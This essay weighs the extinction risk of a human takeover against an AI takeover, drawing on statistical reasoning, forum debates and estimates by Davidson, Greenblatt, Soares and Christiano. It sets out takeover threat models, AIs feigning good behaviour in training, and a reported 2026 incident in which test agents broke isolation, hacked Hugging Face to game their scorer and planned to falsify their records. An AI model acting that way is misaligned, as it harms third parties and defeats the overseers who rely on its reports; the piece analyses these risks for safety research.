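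The upkeep figure also depends on what the ruler wants to do with the resources people use. One contributor to the thread said that an ideal power-seeker would convert all the matter he could reach into stores of energy, to live for as long as physics allowed. He would therefore see any field or river left unconverted as a loss. Another contributor thought such ambitions were rare, because power-seekers seldom have strong preferences about distant galaxies, and most people's values require other people to exist.

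The biggest omission from the sum is moral restraint. Most people would not kill a stranger for 0.11 units of anything, because they think murder is wrong whatever it gains them. But people who decide to take over the world are probably less moral than average, as Davidson argues in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought it plausible that a sufficiently powerful person who cared nothing for others' freedom or welfare would take control of humanity, perhaps to the point of extinction, but found the outcome hard to predict if the person cared even a little.

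A ruler can be less moral than average and still care about some people. Many cruel rulers have been fond of particular people, and some have given to charity. A ruler with only a trace of concern for strangers might let them starve if feeding them took 2 units of his resources, but feed them if it took 0.01. Abundance would therefore make weak benevolence much more effective. It would also make weak malice much more dangerous, because a ruler who mildly disliked a people could kill them without losing labour he needed.

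### Reasons to kill that would also disappear

Automation would remove reasons for killing as well as reasons for sparing people. Settlers in California killed for land, and German officials planned to starve Soviet cities for grain. Dictators have often killed rivals because they feared losing power and then their own lives. A ruler with abundant resources and no possible rivals would have none of these motives. Davidson similarly argues that people with dark traits often hurt others for gain, and would gain less from it once they ruled the world.

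This is a strong reply to anyone who simply imagines a past tyrant with better weapons. Stalin might have killed far fewer people if nobody could have threatened him. But the sum includes the threat as the ruler perceives it, and security would not necessarily change his beliefs. A ruler who believed, as Nazi leaders did, that a whole people was dangerous might feel threatened by people who could do nothing to him. An honest AI adviser could tell him he was wrong, but he could refuse to listen or order it to agree.

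An optimist could go further and argue that a secure ruler would become a better person. He would no longer have to lie or fight for his position, he could ask his AI for the truth at any time, and he would have centuries to reflect. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and making everyone rich would cost him almost nothing. But people often change their minds because something goes wrong in their lives, and very little would go wrong in his. He might spend those centuries amusing himself, or become bored or bitter.

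A long reign is also dangerous under a ruler who is usually content to let people live, because he can reverse a decision to spare them but not a decision to kill them. Suppose the chance that he orders everyone else's death, perhaps in a rage or because of a new belief, is 1 percent each decade. Over 500 years, the chance that he gives the order at least once is about 39 percent. If reflection made him kinder, the risk would fall each decade and the total could be far smaller.

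### Killing everyone else

In most versions of these scenarios, the ruler intends to survive and usually to keep some people with him. Killing everyone else would be among the worst crimes imaginable, but it would not be omnicide. If a ruler killed 95 percent of today's population, as the critic suggests, about 400 million people would remain, more than now live in the United States.

The critic thought the difference hardly mattered if the survivors had no power. The defender answered that they or their descendants might one day be free, but this depends on the ruler's control eventually failing. *AI-enabled coups* cites an argument by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. If a ruler did this worldwide, the survivors might have very little chance of freedom, though other countries might be able to stop a ruler who controlled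 only one. Even with no chance of freedom, 400 million people might be glad to be alive. Neither contributor mentioned this reason to prefer their survival.

The risk of extinction depends on how many people the ruler spares. A population of millions could last as long as he let it, but a circle of fifty could easily die out, as the sixteen survivors RISE planned for could have. A ruler who spared only such a circle would accept a large risk of human extinction. If he kept only machines for company, humanity would become extinct when he died.

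## How much can be inferred from a record without a case

Historians know of no ruler who tried to kill every human being. This is a fact about people who actually ruled, some of them extremely cruel, rather than a guess about what someone would do with absolute power. But a record without cases is hard to interpret. Doctors have the same difficulty when a new drug harms nobody in a trial, because the drug may be harmless or the trial may have been too small to reveal a rare harm.

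### Two rules for zero events

Suppose a drug kills a fraction p of the people who take it. If n patients take it and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them survive is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* sets this chance equal to 5 percent and solves for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true death rate were any higher, more than 95 percent of such trials would include at least one death.

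When none of n patients dies and n is more than about 30, the 95 percent limit on the death rate is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 patients take the drug and none dies, the limit is 1 percent.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives an estimate instead of a limit. He first treated every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so his average before any trials was one half. He then weighted each rate by how probable the results would be at that rate. If the event never happens in n trials, a rate of p gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average is 1/(n + 2). For the 300 patients, that is about a third of a percent.

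### Sixty leaders and no absolute rulers

Leaders of nuclear-armed states are the most relevant sample because they have come closest to having the means to cause human extinction. SciTechDaily's *Dementia, Depression, and the Nuclear Button* describes a study of the health of 51 dead leaders from the nine nuclear-armed countries. *Is the Drive for Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* (2023), a brief from IGCC, a University of California institute, names the nine leaders in office in June 2023. Together these sources cover 60 leaders, but the full total is higher because neither count includes living former leaders such as Bill Clinton.

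As far as anyone knows, none of the 60 leaders tried to end humanity. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5 percent, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/62, or about 1.6 percent. So even if the sample were perfect, as many as one leader in twenty might have such an aim.

A larger sample gives lower figures. Park, in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, studied 1,400 national leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. With a sample of that size, the limit would be about 0.2 percent and the estimate about 0.07 percent. But most of these leaders had no nuclear weapons, so we can infer very little about whether they would have wanted to end humanity from the fact that they didn't. The 60 are only a somewhat better sample, because even a full nuclear attack might leave survivors and a leader would need officers to carry it out.

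The claim about a human takeover concerns people with total control of humanity, and no one has ever had such control. With n = 0, the chance of seeing no cases is 100 percent whatever the true rate is, so the first rule cannot exclude any rate. Laplace's rule gives 1/2, the average he assumed before looking at any evidence.

Laplace's starting assumption suits someone who knows nothing about the subject. We know a good deal about people, so it would be absurd to conclude from that assumption that half of all absolute rulers would want extinction. Laplace recognised this limit when he applied his rule to some 5,000 years of sunrises. He got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood the cause of day and night should be far more confident.

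Suppose someone starts from an estimate of 1 in 1,000, based on what people usually want. The record contains no absolute rulers, so it gives them no reason to change that estimate. Even the 60 nuclear leaders would hardly change it. If they hold the estimate as firmly as Laplace's rule would justify after 998 trials without a case, 60 more such trials lower it only to 1 in 1,060. Nearly all the confidence has to come from knowledge of human motives, and most of that knowledge is about people who depended on others.

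### Shared circumstances and hidden wishes

Both rules treat each leader as an independent trial, but the leaders are far from independent. A new president inherits the previous one's advisers, enemies and war plans. Most of the 60 also knew that a nuclear attack could get their own country destroyed. If that fear restrained all of them, their 60 clean records are largely one piece of evidence, and the same fear would not restrain a ruler with no enemies left. Counting each of the nine states as one trial raises the upper limit to 28 percent and Laplace's estimate to 9 percent.

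How much a record without a case shows also depends on how carefully people looked. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Nobody has systematically checked whether any heads of state want human extinction, and any who did would have good reason to hide it.

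Leaders have hidden things that are much easier to detect than a wish for human extinction. Eisenhower's doctor described his 1955 heart attack as a digestive upset, according to SciTechDaily, and Kennedy's aides lied about his Addison's disease. François Mitterrand kept his advanced prostate cancer secret while he was president of France. Historians learned of these illnesses because doctors and aides knew about them, but a wish that a leader never mentioned or acted on might leave no trace.

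If historians would find out about only one such wish in ten, the upper limit for the 60 leaders rises from 5 percent to about 49 percent. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. A city probably has few burglaries if 99 percent of its people answer a survey and report none, but we could be much less sure if only 10 percent answered. Historians would be more likely to find out about such a wish if Kennedy had held it than if Kim Jong Un did, because they have read many of Kennedy's private papers and almost none of Kim's.

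These gaps weaken the evidence about wishes much more than the evidence about attempts. Anyone seriously trying to kill everybody would need equipment, helpers and time, so some of the effort would probably be discovered. The police found out about RISE even though it had only a handful of members and lasted two months. The lack of any known attempt by a government is therefore fairly good evidence that governments have rarely, if ever, tried.

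### Records that only survivors can read

A successful omnicide would leave nobody to record it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raises this problem in discussing whether physics experiments or natural events could destroy the Earth. Observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, so the lack of such a disaster here doesn't show that they are rare. The paper proposes an upper bound on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that avoids this bias. The bound assumes that those catastrophes are unrelated to human activity, so it doesn't apply to people who kill on purpose.

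The size of the bias depends on how often attempts succeed. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model of natural disasters to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", and the same kind of reasoning applies to omnicide. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like ours, and on half of them, someone tries to kill everyone.

Suppose people attempt human extinction on 500 of 1,000 planets. If nine in ten attempts succeed, 450 planets end up empty. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors have a record of an attempt, so the survivors would estimate the rate at 9 percent when it is really 50 percent. If nine in ten attempts fail, 450 of the 950 planets with survivors have a record of one, so the survivors would estimate 47 percent, which is nearly right.

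Until very recently, any attempt to cause human extinction would almost certainly have failed, because nobody had the means. Failed attempts would have left survivors and usually some evidence, so survivorship bias does little to explain why history contains so few attempts. The bias would become serious if people acquired weapons that reliably killed everyone, since each year of survival would then be weaker evidence that nobody wanted to use them.

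### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that one person in 10 million wants human extinction. That would be 800 of the world's 8 billion people. But if about 200 people rule countries, and rulers are as likely as anyone else to want it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 200 in 10 million, or 1 in 50,000. Almost all of the 800 would have no means of acting on the wish.

Rulers are not a random sample, and people with dark traits may be more likely to gain power. If selection for power made the wish 100 times as common among rulers, which is also an assumption, the chance would rise to 1 in 500. Selection could instead make the wish less common, because people who want extinction may find it harder to win supporters or to persist through a long career.

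Rulers are also replaced, so if each stays in office for five years on average, there are about 4,000 in a century. The chance that at least one of them wants extinction is then about 1 in 2,500 without selection, and about 1 in 25 with it. Most who wanted it would lack the means, and some who had the means as well would do nothing. If a single person took over the world and stayed in power, the chance that this person wanted extinction would be 1 in 10 million without selection, or 1 in 100,000 with it.

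No historical record could confirm rates as low as these. For the rule of three to give an upper limit of 1 in 100,000, historians would need records of 300,000 independent absolute rulers, none of whom had wanted extinction. The assumed rates may be reasonable, but the lack of a past case isn't enough to justify them.

### Imitating people who never had total control

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter use the historical record to argue that imitation learners would be safe. These are AI programs that learn from examples of human behaviour to act as a person would.

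One argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human on both counts. Since training rewards an imitator for being hard to distinguish from a person, a highly advanced imitator would probably do neither.

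Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary, including several in which part of the program pursues its own goals. According to one, the program must simulate human planning, so it must contain a planner that might decide to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is good but rather lazy, and that a program can work out a plan without carrying it out.

The premise about extinction is weaker when extinction is only a risk. Few people would accept the certain death of everyone, but a good imitation of a person might still risk everyone's life. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy took steps that he knew could lead to war, and a faithful imitation of him would presumably have done the same.

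Grilo (2024) posted extracts from the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum that April, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected to its main argument. Barnett agreed that imitation learning was probably safe. But he said nobody had taken total control because nobody had been able to, so the lack of a precedent was no evidence that people would refuse it. He could easily imagine some people with almost unlimited power subjugating everyone else. He thought imitators would be safe mainly because they would not be very powerful, which he considered a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

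Vasco Grilo, who did not write the paper, replied that very few people would even pursue the abilities needed to control humanity, because extra wealth matters less the more one has. Someone given $10 million would rather invest it safely than take great risks to reach $10 trillion. He added that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. He accepted that in a sense there was no data on what a person with total control would do. He was still confident that the vast majority would not want extinction, partly because people seek power to be praised.

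Barnett agreed that diminishing returns would discourage large risks. But he pointed out that plenty of people do seek wealth and power, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it. Barnett too was "pretty confident" that most people would not want human extinction, but he objected to presenting this as if thousands of years of evidence supported it directly.

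Barnett's distinction seems right, and it weakens the argument more as evidence about humans than as evidence about imitators. A program that does only what a person would do in the same position will fail wherever the person would fail, which keeps everyone safe whatever the person wanted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved an earlier theorem that works the same way in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If an event would have been unlikely with a human acting throughout, the theorem sets an upper limit on how likely it becomes when the imitator acts instead. The limit holds whether the human was unwilling or unable to cause the event.

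Some of the reassurance about programs that imitate people comes from the limits of people's abilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a program trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter consider a program that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They argue that a human author could not write a plan that would really work, so a good imitation of one couldn't either. This argument doesn't show what the author would do with a plan that did work.

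The argument also covers few of the most advanced systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as trained to earn rewards while staying close to a purely predictive model. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a summary of a talk, lists human imitation among several ways of preventing a takeover that all appear to make a system less capable. Developers in a race would therefore have a reason to avoid human imitation.

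In the same forum thread, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called the argument extremely naive, saying that a program might imitate people who do want extinction or mass death, such as radical environmentalists, religious extremists and some opponents of procreation. Grilo answered that such people would not be training the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million. He also thought that many who call for extinction would not be willing to cause it, and that religious extremists want more believers rather than extinction. He added that even killing six billion people would leave about as many alive as in 1927.

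Cost is an obstacle for a small group, but it would not stop a misanthropic billionaire or head of state. Grilo's broader reply was that extremists' share of the world's resources matters more than the amount they have, because everyone else would use better technology to defend themselves. This argument holds only if defence keeps up with attack. If a single cheap weapon could kill everyone before anybody could respond, the defenders' greater wealth would not help.

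## Comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover

No record can show how often an absolute ruler would want extinction, so any comparison of human and AI takeovers has to be based on what people and AI systems are like. Tom Davidson made such a comparison in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note from January 2025 that he revised that May. He asked which takeover would lead to the better future overall, and considered extinction as only one part of that question.

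### Better on average, perhaps worse at the extreme

Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution favoured selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly. AI developers try to reward only helpful and honest behaviour, and they can watch a system in training far more closely than anyone can watch a child. To him, current systems already seem nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

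But the people and AIs that would seize power differ from the average person and the average AI. Davidson pictures moral quality as two bell curves, one for humans and a wider one for AIs, because we know much less about what training will produce. Suppose the average human scores 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average AI scores 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and any human or AI below −2 would seize power if they could. The humans who would do so score about −2.4 on average and the AIs about −3.6, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

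Davidson then partly retracts this argument. Whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want the future to contain. An AI might learn to value human happiness without ever learning to accept human control. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that it had failed to make the AI value human happiness. Davidson also doubts that an AI would want anything truly alien, because he thinks people and machines learn much the same concepts from the world.

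A human who seized power would probably be worse than the average person too, and Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI to be cruel out of sadism or revenge. He also worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats from other powerful agents, although a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

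He raises a serious doubt about his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI in automated environments that reward it for finishing tasks, such as writing software or winning games. This training could produce drives to keep making progress and to skip anything the task doesn't require. An AI with such drives might fill the future with something that has almost no value to people.

Several contributors to the forum thread thought Davidson had underestimated how much a takeover would reveal. One argued that if alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) is hard, AIs are more likely to take over and their values are likely to be worse when they do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takes over in 5 percent of cases where it is easy and 50 percent of cases where it is hard. After a takeover, the odds would be ten to one that alignment was hard,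 so the AI in charge would probably have bad values.

Another contributor to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that a clever enough AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards. Training could not distinguish a kind AI from one waiting for a chance to misbehave. AI systems also sometimes learn the wrong goal without any pretence. One example in the thread is an image classifier that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours.

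Someone in the thread replied that Anthropic's model Claude would probably stay nice even if it knew it had complete power over the person it was talking to. Another asked for evidence that Claude would behave differently if it believed it controlled the world. These are fair challenges to the claim that today's systems are secretly hostile. They are less useful for predicting how a system that could take over would behave, because that system would be far more capable than today's and would probably have had much more of the kind of training that worries Davidson.

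One contributor to the thread thought that a human is probably scarier than an AI with the same amount of power. But an AI's power has no biological limit, so AI could still be more likely to cause extinction even if its values were better on average.

### How people might die after an AI takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then alive on average. He puts the chance that it would cause human extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent. He counts some forced changes to people's minds as deaths, but not the uploading of people who agree to it.

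His extinction estimate has three parts.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Relation to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Side effect |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause it | Mostly an instrumental aim |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | Final or instrumental aim |

Together these total 22 to 24 percent, depending on how much they overlap. The figure for expected deaths is higher because he thinks about 35 percent of people would still die in the other 75 percent of cases.

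The largest risk comes from factories and power plants that grow so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the planet of life. An AI that had no reason to care about people would let this happen. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month. With that delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare people might be enough for the AI to do so.

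He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. Training might leave it with a little concern for people, or others, such as an alien civilisation it met later, might reward it for keeping them alive. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, or several AIs might be locked in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down. An AI might also never get around to it, as often happens with people's easiest and least urgent plans. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance, or about 70, that the AI has a slight motive and that it is enough.

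An AI might also have a strong motive to spare people, or no wish to expand quickly. After allowing for this, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25 percent, which includes the 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

A reader who commented on the notes thought 85 percent was much too high and put the figure at 10 to 15 percent at most. The reader argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about people, the AI would probably not have taken over. An AI that did take over was more likely to have a distorted kind of concern, and to fill the world with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. If the figure were 12 percent instead of 85, slight motives would save people after about 10 percent of takeovers, and Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll would have to be much higher.

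By Greenblatt's estimates, an active wish to kill accounts for only about a sixth of the extinction risk. He thinks such motives are unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably stop caring so specifically about the people now alive. This debate started with a forum comment that almost no competent humans have extinction as a goal. If Greenblatt is right, the same is true of most AIs that would take over, so humans and AIs differ fairly little in this respect. A larger difference may be that an AI could be completely indifferent to whether people live, while a human ruler would probably have at least some reason to accept a month's delay.

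### The cost of leaving people alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered an AI that was completely indifferent to humans. He pointed out that it could burn living things for energy to do whatever it wanted slightly faster. It could also mine asteroids, but it would have no reason to choose between the two when it could do both. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first, and Soares thought it would be easier for the first to take humanity apart than to guard against this forever.

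Soares compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. He agreed that an AI that felt that way about people would spare them, but thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

By Soares's own figures, an AI would gain little energy from the biosphere. From memory, he put the energy in a square metre of biosphere at about ten times what a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so on that estimate all life on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second.

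The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in reply. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. For humanity today, a trillionth is about 100 dollars a year. People spend far more than that on things they care little about, and one of Christiano's examples was respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI could easily end up with some slight preference about the civilisation that created it. Because the AI would gain so little from killing everyone, that preference would decide the matter, whether the AI wanted people to live or to die.

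Christiano still thought there was about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He was most worried about war between AI systems, because a delay of a few days, which hardly matters to a whole civilisation, can decide a war. He also thought a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to control them, and that an AI might have unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than Soares's case of an AI that cared only about resources.

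Soares answered that his essay deliberately addressed only what an indifferent AI would do, not whether an AI would be indifferent. He conceded that people might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he expected an AI that cared about something like humans to build an improved imitation of us, which he would still count as killing us. He also expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he was less worried about long wars between AIs.

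Another commenter responded to Soares's argument about a rival superintelligence by saying that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems to answer Soares if the AI has already won, but not if it is still fighting for control.

Soares did not dispute that sparing people would take few resources, so the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI would care at all. In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which implies a 33 percent chance of extinction if an AI takes over. He later lowered the 50 percent estimate to about 20 percent.

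The same argument applies to a human ruler with the same technology, because even weak benevolence or malice would be enough to decide whether everyone else lives. Hardly anyone is completely indifferent to that, and most people would prefer that others live. This supports the claim about competent humans better than the historical record does.

### Could AI cause extinction by accident?

The risk Greenblatt considers largest requires no intention to kill, but a RAND Corporation study found that human extinction would be very hard to cause even on purpose. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

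The researchers concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They still thought engineered diseases were a plausible threat, though the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also thought that very powerful greenhouse gases, produced on a huge scale, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

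Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He lists four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid discovery, and the ability to keep going once society had collapsed. The study covers whether an AI could cause extinction but not whether it would try.

This is compatible with Greenblatt's view because the two describe different situations. In RAND's scenarios, the AI has to cause extinction while people can still resist. In Greenblatt's, the AI has already taken over, has up to 300 years, and is rebuilding the planet for its own purposes. RAND did not examine industrial growth on that scale, so its study is weak evidence that such growth would not cause extinction as a side effect. It is better evidence about the takeover itself, because an AI that killed most people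 to win would probably leave survivors unless it set out to hunt them down.

If extinction required intention in every case, Greenblatt's estimate of the risk would exclude industrial expansion and fall to about 9 percent. A human ruler's wishes would also matter more. Of Vermeer's four requirements, the ruler would lack only the aim, since obedient machines could supply control of the physical systems and the ability to continue without society, and a ruler who had already won would have little need to hide.

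### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

All these estimates are about AI systems that don't exist yet, but there is some evidence about what motivates current ones. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Greenblatt. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

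OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that they couldn't solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer that they thought would check their work. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents hoped that Hugging Face's data would help them cheat on the test.

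The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help one another. When they planned to falsify records of their own actions, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

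None of the reported motives was a wish to hurt people. The damage to Hugging Face was closer to a side effect, since the agents wanted information and ignored the company's right to protect it. This fits Greenblatt's view that indifference is a greater danger than hostility. It also supports Davidson's doubt about training AIs to succeed at tasks. The agents knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway, which is some evidence against his more hopeful point about average values.

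One incident is limited evidence. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives. To analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of another model, which OpenAI used for research and did not intend to release.

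The incident is also relevant to Christiano's fear of war between AI systems. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If AIs cooperate this readily, war between them seems less likely, but a joint takeover seems easier. However, copies of one model may cooperate much better than systems built by rival companies, and even these agents sometimes came into conflict.

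### How much likelier a human takeover would have to be

The risk of extinction from each kind of takeover is the chance that the takeover happens multiplied by the chance that extinction follows. Greenblatt estimates that extinction would follow 25 percent of AI takeovers. If that is right, and extinction would follow 1 percent of human takeovers, a human takeover would have to be 25 times as likely as an AI takeover to carry the same risk. The 1 percent is only an assumption, and it has to include extinction caused by a ruler's neglect or gambles as well as by a wish to kill everyone.

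The table shows how this ratio changes with both figures. The 9 percent column leaves out Greenblatt's estimate of the risk from industrial expansion, and the 90 percent column is for someone who thinks an AI would almost certainly not care about people.

| Extinction after a human takeover | If 9% of AI takeovers cause extinction | If 25% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 250 | 900 |
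| 1% | 9 | 25 | 90 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 5 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 9 |

Uncertainty about the human figure lowers the ratio. If someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent and the ratio is 5. The ratio would be 25 if they instead used 1 percent, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. Even a small chance that absolute power makes people much more dangerous than we expect can therefore lower the ratio a great deal.

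The ratio helps in judging measures that reduce one danger and increase the other. Making AI more obedient should make AI takeovers rarer, but it would also give an ambitious person a more reliable tool for seizing power. If only extinction mattered, and its probability were 25 percent after an AI takeover and 1 percent after a human one, such a measure would be worthwhile unless it caused more than 25 human takeovers for each AI takeover it prevented. If the probability after a human takeover were 10 percent, the limit would be 2.5 human takeovers.

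Counting deaths can also narrow the gap. Greenblatt expects half of the people alive to die after an AI takeover. If a human ruler would kill 10 percent on average (another invented figure), an AI takeover would be only five times as deadly.

### Tyranny, cruelty and a wasted future

A takeover could be terrible without causing extinction. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys ways in which human decisions about AI could lead to something at least as bad as extinction. One is a lasting totalitarian regime that uses AI to impose its values on everyone and makes resistance impossible. Martin rated its severity as moderate to high and its plausibility as low, because totalitarian states are rare. He rated war higher on both counts. These ratings were first impressions, and the low plausibility is for such a regime arising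 at all, so it does not apply once one person has seized all power, which is already a form of tyranny.

Survivors would be powerless after either a human or an AI takeover, so the clearer difference between the two is the likelihood of cruelty. A contributor to the thread on Davidson's note listed human reasons for making others suffer, including revenge, envy, religious dogma, deterrence and ideas of justice. The contributor expected few AIs to make people suffer, because doing so would not help them achieve most of the goals they might have. Greenblatt mentions, however, that an AI might hurt people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Another contributor thought that partly successful training could be worse than complete failure, presumably because the AI would then take an interest in people without wanting what is good for them.

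Someone who thinks that some lives are worse than death could consider a human takeover worse than an AI takeover, despite a lower risk of extinction, if it made lasting cruelty more likely. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 100 and a future of lasting torture as a loss of 1,000. Suppose a human takeover leads to extinction 1 percent of the time and torture 3 percent of the time, while an AI takeover leads to extinction 25 percent of the time and torture 0.3 percent of the time. The expected loss is 31 for the human takeover and 28 for the AI takeover. If lasting torture counts as a loss of only 500, the figures become 16 and 26.5, and the AI takeover is worse. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people disagree about how bad each outcome would be.

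Many writers in this debate also care about what happens beyond Earth over millions of years. A contributor to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought most of the universe might turn out well under a human dictator, because he could not watch or quickly command planets many light years away and so would do most of his harm close to home. Another replied that most people have firm and sometimes ugly beliefs about how every society ought to live, and that a dictator could send machines to enforce his.

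An AI might waste more of the future than a human would, because it might not want anyone to live on distant planets. Davidson expects an AI with a mixture of drives to waste large parts of the universe but still create a great deal that people would value. Someone who cares only about people now alive can ignore this question and will put much more weight on Greenblatt's figure for deaths.

Survivors of a human takeover might have a better chance of recovery than survivors of an AI takeover, unless technology had made the human ruler immortal and his regime permanent. An AI ruler would be more capable than the survivors and would not age, so their recovery would probably depend on it changing its mind.

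One contributor suggested a more hopeful arrangement, in which people appoint an AI as a guardian for a fixed term and can then replace it. When the contributor asked Claude about this, it said it would take power only to prevent a catastrophe and would work to hand that power back. An AI's statements about how it would use power, like a person's, are weak evidence of what it would do. People would also have chosen this guardian, whereas an AI that seized power would have shown it was willing to act without their consent.

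### When a human takeover is also an AI takeover

The two kinds of takeover overlap. A contributor to the thread pointed out that any human who took over would depend on AI to observe, decide and act, and that any AI that took over would be the product of human design and training. The contributor asked whether the result would be good, bad, or just alien and weird if Elon Musk ruled through a brain implant connected to his company's AI.

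In the most worrying mixed case, a ruler seizes power with AI that he believes is obedient and later loses control of it. Suppose this happens after 20 percent of human takeovers and extinction follows 25 percent of the time, as in Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeovers. That alone makes extinction 5 percent likely after a human takeover. If the other 80 percent of rulers keep control and cause extinction 1 percent of the time, the total is 5.8 percent. A human takeover would then have to be only about four times as likely as an AI takeover to carry the same extinction risk, instead of 25 times as likely if every ruler kept control.

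On these numbers, most of the extinction risk from human takeovers comes from rulers who never wanted extinction but failed to control their AI systems. How often this would happen depends on who seizes power. A careful government might test its systems for years. One contributor was more worried about people who steal a powerful AI from a company that has judged it too dangerous to use in research. Such thieves would be ruthless and in a hurry, and they would probably know less about the system than its developers.

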